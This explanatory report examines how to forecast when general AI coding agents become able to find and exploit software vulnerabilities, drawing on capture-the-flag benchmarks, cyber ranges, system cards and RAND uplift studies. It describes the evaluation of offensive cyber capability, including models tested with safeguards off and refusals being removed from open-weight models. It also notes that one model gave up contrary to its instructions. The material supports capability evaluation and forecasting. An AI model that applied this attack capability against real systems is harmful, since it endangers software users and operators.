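# Forecasting when general AI coding agents become able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities

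## What is being forecast and what would count as arrival

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and code. During 2025 and 2026, the strongest of them became able to find security flaws in widely used software and turn some of those flaws into working attacks. Their developers had trained them mainly to write code, reason and carry out long tasks, and at least one company, Anthropic, has said it did not explicitly train its model for these security skills. How well anyone could have predicted the timing depends on which skill the prediction covers, the test conditions and the standard of success.

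### From purpose-built tools to general agents

A general coding agent is a general-purpose language model that writes and runs code, uses tools and works through many steps without help. It can read a program's source files, run the program, look at the result and choose what to try next. People use the same agent to repair a web page or to look for a security flaw, changing only the request.

Automated bug-hunting is much older than these agents. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. By May 2025 Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service that runs fuzzers on open-source software, had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects. But fuzzers need people to guide them. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 new vulnerabilities that a researcher found in a media framework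 that had already been fuzzed for seven years. That fuzzing had reached only about 19% of the framework's code.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought something closer to an automated hacker. Its *Cyber Grand Challenge* started with over 100 teams and ended in August 2016 with a final between seven purpose-built machines, which found and patched flaws in custom software on a closed network. The first prize was $2 million. The winning machine, Mayhem, then competed against the best human teams and came last. DARPA (2016) reported that the programme's manager had thought any other place "would be shocking".

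Engineers built Mayhem for that one job. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic instead tested a general model, Claude Opus 4.6. They put it in a simulated computer with open-source projects and standard tools, including fuzzers, but gave it no special instructions on using the tools and no custom software to guide the search. They validated more than 500 high-severity flaws that the model found, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades in heavily fuzzed code. Besides fuzzing, the model could read the code, study past fixes and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

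### Three skills that are easy to run together

Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A flaw that the software's maintainers did not already know about is a zero-day. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into something that makes the software do what the attacker wants. A whole attack combines many steps, from first getting into a network to taking control of the target.

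A cyberattack is roughly like burgling an office building. Discovery is noticing that the lock on a side door is faulty. Exploit development is making a tool that opens that lock. The whole attack is getting through the door, finding a set of keys, working out which floor holds the records room and leaving with the files.

The ability to find vulnerabilities and the ability to exploit them need not arrive together, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating the two. The clearest evidence comes from the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. When asked to write exploits for these flaws, the model produced two in several hundred runs costing about $4,000, and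 both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. In March 2026, then, AI could plainly find serious browser flaws but could exploit them only on a generous reading of the term. By April, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

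Tests can also blur the line between discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it. Many ask for a proof-of-concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw is real. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, which falls well short of using it to cause harm. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of when agents will be able to develop working exploits.

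A whole attack also involves more than finding a flaw and exploiting it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a standard seven-stage model of an attack in which exploitation is only the fourth stage. They criticize tests of AI for concentrating on exploitation and neglecting other work, such as avoiding detection and keeping a foothold. An intruder may also get far without any zero-days by using known flaws and badly configured machines, but a long attack requires a plan that holds up through many steps and setbacks.

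### How the tests work

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security puzzle in which the player breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its puzzles from "technical non-expert" up to "expert", the level of someone with ten or more years in the field. Even an expert puzzle tests only one narrow skill.

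A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent must carry out a chain of attack steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", where the agent must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Completing the attack is therefore evidence that an agent could attack small, weakly defended companies, but AISI says it cannot tell whether the same model could attack a well-defended one.

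A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold and the token budget, both of which the tester chooses. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In AISI's trials, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run with the larger budget cost only around $10. A test with a small token budget can therefore date the arrival of a skill months too late.

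Testers also allow different numbers of attempts. A pass@1 score is the average success rate of single attempts, while pass@16 gives a model credit for a task if any of sixteen attempts succeeds. According to Epoch AI, AISI's scores are pass@1, while OpenAI reports pass@12 on its CTF puzzles and pass@16 on its ranges. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 81% when *p* is 10% and *k* is sixteen. The difference between pass@1 and pass@16 is usually smaller over a whole set of tasks, because the model fails some tasks on every attempt, but the two kinds of score still should not be plotted on the same graph.

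The right rule depends on the skill. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws can fail fifteen times in private and lose only money, but an intruder on a monitored network may get only one try.

### Four meanings of arrival

"Arrival" can mean the first demonstrated case of a model finding and exploiting a vulnerability, reliable success in a stated share of attempts (commonly 50% or 80%), success at a lower cost than a human expert's, or the presence of the skill in models anyone can use.

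Evaluators have run many models on the same range, "The Last Ones", so its results show how far apart these dates can be. The dates below come from AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May, and a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which CAISI (2026) published in July.

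| Meaning of arrival | Result on "The Last Ones" | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrated case | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
| Success in at least half of attempts | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Success in at least 80% of attempts | Best model at 7 of 10 | Not yet in July 2026 |
| Cost below an expert's | Probably met by the first completions | April 2026 |
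| Publicly released closed models | Four models had completed it | By July 2026 |
| A model anyone can download | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | Summer 2026 |

The May date for "at least half" is uncertain because six successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The improvement from three successes to six came from a later checkpoint (a saved stage in training) of the same model, so a forecaster who watched only for new product names would have missed it.

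The security company Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an expert charges $100 an hour, twenty hours of work costs $2,000. A model that succeeds three times in ten is then cheaper than the expert as long as each attempt costs less than $600. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run on the range at about $85 for Opus 4.6, which got only halfway on average. At a success rate of three in ten, Mythos Preview could have cost seven times as much per run and still roughly matched the expert's cost. This comparison assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the money spent on tokens, which is true on a range but doubtful on a live network.

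The cost of finding a zero-day is harder to state accurately. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which of about a thousand runs would find the flaw. Together, the runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

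Low cost can also come well before reliability. The two crude Firefox exploits from Opus 4.6 cost about $2,000 each, even though the model failed in more than 99% of its attempts. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) also reports roughly $2,000 per exploit for Mythos Preview's work on Windows flaws. The cost per exploit was about the same, but the task was much harder. A cost forecast is therefore of little use unless it holds the task fixed.

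Availability also takes two forms. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, and the developer can refuse or block requests. The joint assessment tested the American closed models with those safeguards switched off, so its scores reflect more capability than an ordinary customer would get. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and users can often remove its refusals. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the range once in ten attempts in July, and Moonshot then released the weights, as TechInformed reported. By the loosest standard, the skill became available as a free download about four months after a model first showed it.

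Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models, though. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the code behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the leading models achieved in about 20 cases. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that "Mythos-level models" would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3's single completion does not settle that prediction, because a downloadable model can succeed once without being as good as Mythos Preview.

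A forecast is easier to score if it answers a specific question, such as "By what date will a model with downloadable weights complete 'The Last Ones' in at least five of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each?" Kimi K3 would not have met this threshold. The question "When will AI be able to hack?" is harder to score because it had several defensible answers between 2025 and the summer of 2026, and nearly any forecaster could claim afterwards that one of them matched their forecast.

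### Why there is no plan to read

DARPA published the goal, rules and prize money for its contest, along with the date of the final, so outsiders could look up when machines would compete at finding flaws. General coding agents have no such schedule, because their security skill comes as a by-product. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's abilities to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that is right, even a developer's full training plan could lack a date for when its agents will be able to develop exploits.

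Developers learn much of what they know about a model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities by testing the finished model. Ben Asher and colleagues, who worked for the company that built Opus 4.6, write that they "were surprised" by how many old Firefox flaws it could reproduce. AISI, which measures models from outside the companies that build them, has tracked a steep rise in the length of security tasks that models can complete, but it says the trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

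Forecasters therefore work from indirect signs. Developers say what they trained for and what they expect next. CTF scores go back furthest, but the best models now score close to the maximum on many of these tests. Task-length measurements convert scores into hours of expert work, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. General coding benchmarks might give early warning if security skill follows from coding skill. Counts of bugs found in real software avoid the artificiality of puzzles, but they rise with the money people spend on searching as well as with the model's ability. Tests of exploits and multi-step attacks come closest to measuring the ability being forecast, but the hardest public exploit tests appeared only after Mythos Preview did. People also made explicit predictions in surveys, on forecasting platforms, in written scenarios and in company documents, and the wording of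 each prediction determines which kind of arrival it was about.

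## What developers have said about training for cyber skill

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They called its cyber skill "a downstream consequence" of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They added that whatever makes the model better at patching flaws also makes it better at exploiting them.

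The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement rules out training aimed at cyber skill, but not security material in the training data or coding exercises that happen to teach the same skill. Some coverage dropped the qualifier. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, said that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". That is a claim about what the training contained, not just its purpose. It would be false if the model had practised on thousands of memory bugs while learning to repair software, but Anthropic's statement could still be true.

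### Degrees of specific training

A developer could say "we did not specifically train it for security" about several quite different models.

Almost every model learns from some security text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of writing and code, much of it from the public web. This data includes many security advisories, write-ups of old flaws and the code changes that fixed them, unless the developer filters all of this out.

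After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. These tasks can include debugging exercises. Working out why a program crashes is close to finding a vulnerability, since many vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs that an attacker can reach. A developer could set thousands of such exercises without thinking of any of them as security training.

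A developer can also include security tasks in reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the model for finding known flaws or solving CTF challenges. This is what people usually mean by specific training. The boundary is unclear, because developers also use security examples to teach models what to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports that model's test results and safety measures, describes a catalogue of cyber requests that the company uses for this purpose. A developer that doesn't want to raise a model's security skill may therefore still train it on a fair amount of security material.

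Finally, a developer can build a dedicated security model. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes its first preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive" on security tasks, meaning that it refuses fewer of them. OpenAI did not intend the preview to be much more skilled than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to outperform that model on every cyber test.

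According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters detect a security request, they usually pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Someone comparing the two products' scores could wrongly conclude that Fable 5 had received less cyber training than Mythos 5.

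### From by-product to goal

Six months before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic described a deliberate effort to improve the security skills of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says that Claude's security skills had until then been "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants", and that the company no longer wanted to rely on this. A small research team worked on making the model better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware.

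Anthropic credits this effort with letting Sonnet 4.5 match or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released only two months earlier, at finding code vulnerabilities and at other security skills. On Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 did with ten. The gain looks large for a small team, but some of it may have come from general progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was a new model and Anthropic did not publish a version without the security work.

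It is unclear how this fits with the April statement about Mythos Preview. "These capabilities" may refer mainly to writing exploits, which the Sonnet 4.5 team had not worked on. Alternatively, Anthropic may have folded the vulnerability-finding exercises into its general training, where they no longer counted as explicit training for anything, or it may have dropped them. The public wording fits all three explanations, which have quite different implications for a forecaster.

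In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) advertised "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" and gave much the same explanation that Anthropic later gave for Mythos Preview, that general improvements "also translate" into jumps in capability. Seven weeks later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the next model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first that OpenAI classed as "High" in cyber capability.

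### What direct training did for GPT-5.3-Codex

Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release on three kinds of short security tasks. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex found the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. If direct training is powerful, GPT-5.3-Codex should have done much better than both. Irregular's earlier *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex gives somewhat different scores for that model than the later rerun does.

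| Average success rate | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex, rerun | GPT-5.2-Codex, earlier test | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 86% | 68% | 79% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Evasion of defences | 53% | 52% | 49% | 53% |

Vulnerability research and exploitation is the category closest to what OpenAI trained for, and the directly trained model scored slightly lower there than both of the others. GPT-5.2-Codex's score in that category differs by five points between Irregular's two evaluations, and its network score differs by eleven, so a three-point gap is too small to show whether the training helped or hurt.

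The test conditions also differed. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own command-line tool, with web search on, and ran the older models in its in-house agent. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular then made it continue. These numbers don't show which models the change of scaffold helped.

The comparison makes it unlikely that direct training gave GPT-5.3-Codex a gain anything like the leap in Firefox exploits between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A gain that large would probably have shown up somewhere in Irregular's results, and none did. Irregular also ran the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attack scenarios, and it completed none of them, the same result as GPT-5.2-Codex.

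But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training without a version of GPT-5.3-Codex that is identical except for the vulnerability training. OpenAI has also not said how much of this training it did, and the effect of a small amount would tell us little about the effect of a large amount. Irregular's category mixes code analysis with reverse engineering, cryptography and exploitation, whereas OpenAI says only that it trained the model to identify vulnerabilities. The category average could therefore hide a real improvement in that one skill.

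OpenAI's launch announcement reports a CTF score of 77.6% for the new model, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the system card published the same day reports that the two performed equally on professional-level CTF challenges. The card's score is pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while the announcement gives no scoring rule. If the announcement used something closer to the average success rate per attempt, both results could be true, because the new model could be more reliable without being able to solve anything new.

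On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, OpenAI reports 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference amounts to about three successful runs. The clearest gain was on OpenAI's cyber ranges, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. Persistence through long chains of steps helps in those scenarios, and OpenAI interprets the result as a sign of better autonomy over long tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of general command-line skill, up from 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The biggest security gain therefore came on tasks where general progress would have produced a gain anyway, which is weak evidence that the first round of direct training added little.

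### What later system cards say

Anthropic has repeated its explanation, with a hedge, for two later models. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that any security skill "likely emerges" from general capabilities rather than from targeted training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, calls the model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and again says that its skill "likely" reflects general gains. Anthropic knows what it trained Opus 5 on, so the hedge suggests that it cannot say for certain which parts of that training produced the skill.

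The cards for the more capable Mythos models contain less information about cyber training. The June card for Mythos 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, describe the training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Neither card includes a statement like the one about Opus 5 in its summary, training section or introduction to the cyber chapter. This does not mean that Anthropic trained the Mythos models for security, but forecasters should not assume that the April statement about Mythos Preview also applies to its successors.

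The cards allow a rough comparison between Opus 5 and the Mythos models, because Anthropic ran all of them, with safeguards off, on two of its own tests. In one, the model has to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software and get as far as it can towards exploiting it. The other is a version of the Firefox exploit experiment.

| Model | Anthropic's description of its training | Found a flaw | Full Firefox exploit |
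|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not "explicitly" trained for these capabilities | 76.7% of targets | 70.8% of attempts |
| Mythos 5 | General description of data only | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | "Not specifically trained for cyber tasks" | 79.4% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | General description of data only | 78.7% | 98.0% |

All four models find flaws at nearly the same rate, but they differ widely at exploiting them. Anthropic says Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general evaluations and ahead on some, yet Opus 5 trails by 36 percentage points on the Firefox test. Something those general evaluations don't measure must account for the gap. One possible explanation is that the Mythos models received security training. Another is that Mythos 5 is stronger overall in ways the general evaluations miss, since Anthropic describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has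 the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

If Anthropic's description of Opus 5 is accurate, the model is also the best evidence that considerable cyber skill can develop without specific training. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, produced a full Firefox exploit in only 8.8% of attempts. Opus 5 had a solve rate of 33.7% on a nine-challenge subset of CyScenarioBench, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex, which was trained directly on vulnerabilities, had completed no scenarios in February. The scaffolds and the selection of challenges may have differed, but five months of general progress seems to have improved performance more than OpenAI's first attempt at direct training did.

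The same card reports an AISI test in which an early version of Opus 5 completed the range "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts. No model had reached the 80% mark in the joint British and American assessment published the same month.

Opus 5's improvement at finding flaws is harder to judge because Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 conflict. In the June card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 found a flaw in 61.5% of targets, but in the July card it reported 38.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so Anthropic probably printed the failure rate by mistake in one of the cards. If the June figure is correct, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 percentage points, less than half the gain implied by the July card.

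### Why the answer matters to a forecaster

If security skill comes from general ability, a forecaster can extend the trends in coding, reasoning and long tasks to estimate when models will reach the level that exploits require. Every developer that reaches that level, including developers of open-weight models, will then have a model with the skill, whether it wants one or not. Avoiding security training would delay this little or not at all.

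If the skill depends on specific training, when it appears depends on when developers decide to train for it. A developer could raise a model's cyber scores sharply in one release while its general benchmark scores barely moved, and two models that were equally good at programming could differ widely at writing exploits. The useful clues would then be a company's priorities, such as the team Anthropic assigned to Sonnet 4.5. In its May announcement, OpenAI said it expects to offer "even more cyber-capable models in the future", but that statement gives no date.

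A sudden jump in cyber skill isn't reliable evidence of specific training, because steady general progress can produce a jump in a task with many steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each one independently with probability *p*, so its chance of finishing is *p*^10. If *p* is 78%, the model finishes about 8% of the time, and if *p* rises to 94%, it finishes about 54% of the time. That is roughly the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the Firefox test. Real exploits don't divide into ten equal steps, but the arithmetic shows how a skill can follow general ability closely and still seem to appear suddenly.

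Both explanations can also apply at once. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to improve the skills defenders need without working on exploitation. But if Carlini and colleagues are right that the same improvements help with both, training models to find and patch flaws could also enable them to exploit flaws sooner, even though nobody trained them for that.

Outsiders can check very little of this. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the release of Mythos 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot count the security tasks in a model's training, see whether exercises built for one model were reused for the next, or find out what a company means by "explicit". Carlini and colleagues point out that a model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about, so outsiders can rule out simple memorization in those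 cases, though the model could still have practised on hundreds of similar flaws.

A developer could settle the question by training two copies of one pretrained model in the same way, except that only one receives security tasks, and then testing both for discovery and exploitation. This requires access to the model and its training process, and none of the comparisons above comes close to it. Without such an experiment, a forecaster can treat the date implied by the general trend as a rough latest date, since security training could make the skill arrive earlier but would be unlikely to delay it.

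## What capture-the-flag scores showed

The longest public record of that general trend comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. These are easy to score automatically, and past results from human contestants often show how hard each one is. On Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, the best score rose from about 35% in December 2024 to 100% in April 2026.

### Forty puzzles from four competitions

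*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) draws its tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *Cybench*, 2024) lists 17 tasks from a HackTheBox contest that drew 4,493 teams, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and a few fit no category.

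The measure of difficulty is first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve the task during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time is more objective than a rating an organizer assigns in advance, but it reflects the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, so a typical professional would need longer.

Developers usually quote scores from the unguided setting, in which the agent gets a description and some starting files and must retrieve the flag by itself. An easier setting guides the agent through the intermediate steps with a series of questions. All the Cybench scores below are unguided.

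Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks, and no model solved a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. Part of this apparent limit came from the test conditions. Each model had one attempt of at most 15 rounds and could see only its last three actions and their results.

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model. The US institute ran Cybench with up to 100 messages per attempt and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. The earlier o1-preview model, which had scored 10% in the original test, averaged 26%. It solved tasks with first solve times of 20 and 32 minutes on every attempt. The model was the same, so the increase came from improvements to the test, and joining the two results into a trend line would wrongly show it as an improvement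 in the model.

### From 35% to the ceiling

The best model in the December test was o1, which solved 35% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1) and 45% in at least one of ten attempts. It solved 13 tasks on every attempt, never solved 22, and solved the other five only some of the time. Human solve times predicted its results well.

| First human solve time | Tasks | Solved by o1 at least once in ten attempts |
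|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 minutes | 11 | 11 |
| 20 to 75 minutes | 13 | 7 |
| 78 minutes to 25 hours | 16 | 0 |

A year later the best score was 82%, according to Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes. The median forecast had been 62%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, achieved the best score.

Scores rose unevenly. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks AI benchmarks related to takeover scenarios, lists Opus 4 at 38% in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 at 38% in August. Sonnet 4.5 then scored 55% in September, or 60% by Anthropic's later count. Nearly all of the year's progress came in under four months.

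Anthropic had also tried to improve Sonnet 4.5's security skills specifically, so targeted training may explain part of the September jump. By contrast, Anthropic described Opus 4.5's cyber gains in its system card as "within expectation" for general improvements in coding and long-horizon reasoning. Nobody has published a test that separates the two causes.

Anthropic reported Cybench scores in three successive system cards, and the score for Opus 4.5 is different in each.

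| System card | Tasks run | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39 | 82% | | |
| February 2026 | 37 | 79% | 93% | |
| April 2026 | 35 | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The April figures for the two older models come from *Section 3*, an online summary that gives the values in the card's chart. Anthropic explains in the card that it had found errors in its grading, which marked some correct answers as wrong. The set of tasks also shrank each time, so the errors may not account for the whole change.

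Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 tasks on all ten attempts. Anthropic left out the benchmark's other five tasks because of infrastructure problems. Even if the model had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark. At least 11 of the 35 must have been among the benchmark's 16 hardest tasks, none of which any model had solved in December 2024.

On the corrected scores, though, Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling in February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated even then, on the uncorrected score of 93%, because the model succeeded on nearly every attempt. Zhang and colleagues had intended Cybench to remain relevant "for years to come", but it lasted about 18 months.

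### Why the S-curve gave too late a date

Scores on a fixed set of tasks tend to follow an S-curve as models improve. A weak model can solve only the easiest few tasks, so early improvements add little to its score. The score rises fastest when the model's ability is near the difficulty of most of the tasks, then more slowly once only the hardest few remain.

On Cybench, 22 of the 40 tasks have first solve times between 20 minutes and 2 hours 39 minutes, a range of only three doublings. An agent that could solve every task up to 11 minutes and none longer would score 27.5%, and raising that limit to 2 hours 39 minutes would bring its score to 82.5%. Real agents don't have such a sharp cutoff (o1 failed a 29-minute task ten times and solved a 75-minute one every time), but this shows how a moderate gain in ability can produce most of the rise from 35% to 82%.

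A forecaster can extend an S-curve by converting each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Log-odds are zero at 50% and grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. If ability improves steadily, they should rise in a roughly straight line.

The best score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, an increase of about 2.1 in log-odds (from −0.62 to 1.52). Reaching 95%, where the log-odds are 2.94, would require a further increase of 1.4. At the same pace, that would take two-thirds of a year, until around the end of August 2026. But Opus 4.6 was already at or near the ceiling in February, and Mythos Preview was at it in April.

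A straight line gave a better forecast than the S-curve. The score rose by 47 percentage points in 2025, and at that rate it would reach 95% in the second week of April. The line's accuracy was mostly luck, since it passes 100% in May, but it does point to a weakness in the S-curve forecast. That forecast uses log-odds, which suits a benchmark with a long tail of ever harder tasks, but Cybench has few such tasks. Seven tasks took the first human team longer than 2 hours 39 minutes, and six of those took under eight hours, so an agent that has reached 82% has few harder tasks left to solve.

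The forecast is also very sensitive to the scores used. Correcting one developer's grading errors raises Opus 4.5's score from 82% to 89%, which moves the forecast four months earlier, from late August to late April.

The starting score is no more reliable. The American institute tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools, and it ran all 40 tasks in its own scaffold, while Anthropic ran 39 in a different one. If a better set-up had given o1 a higher score, the measured rise would have been smaller and the forecast date later still. The forecast date also depends on the period used. Extending only the steep rise from August to November 2025 gives a date in mid-February 2026, almost exactly when Opus 4.6 appeared. However, a forecaster in November could not have known to extend that period alone.

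### The AI Security Institute's four tiers

AISI divides its own CTF suite into four tiers by the skill a person would need. Its joint report with the American institute defines a technical non-expert as someone with a technical job, such as a software engineer, but little or no security knowledge. An apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience, a practitioner has three to ten, and an expert is a veteran with deep knowledge of several areas. The tiers are less objective than Cybench's solve times because reviewers assign them by judgement.

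Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the figure at just over 10% in early 2024, so most of the rise came after that.

Scores on expert tasks rose later and faster than scores on easier ones. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

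A forecaster could not have extrapolated that rise. A score of zero doesn't show how close models are to solving a task, and its log-odds are minus infinity, so a trend line has no starting point. AISI also had few hard tasks at first, and only two of the 47 it used in December 2024 were at expert level in any skill. In 2024, scores on the lower tiers showed that models were improving, but not how much harder expert tasks were than apprentice ones.

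Token budgets may explain some of the apparent speed of improvement. In the results AISI published with its Mythos Preview evaluation, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the two upper tiers and 2.5 million on the two lower ones. If the models that failed expert tasks before April 2025 had smaller budgets, larger budgets might have led to the first success sooner. AISI has since found that raising these limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving, according to a summary in *Updates on AISI's work*.

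The tiers have one clear advantage over Cybench as evidence. AISI's experts wrote 32 of the 47 tasks in the 2024 suite privately, so those tasks were much less likely to be in models' training data. In April 2026, models also still scored below the maximum on the expert tier. AISI uses results from its narrow tasks to estimate how many hours of expert work a model can do, according to its May post on the pace of progress.

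### People with chatbots, and agents alone

CTF scores describe an AI system working alone. Two studies from RAND, an American research organization, examined first people with AI help and then agents on the same set of challenges.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized controlled trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three chains of security challenges. Half of the participants worked with AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without them.

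Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. Half of the people with AI access ran into refusals from the AI's safeguards, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests.

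RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

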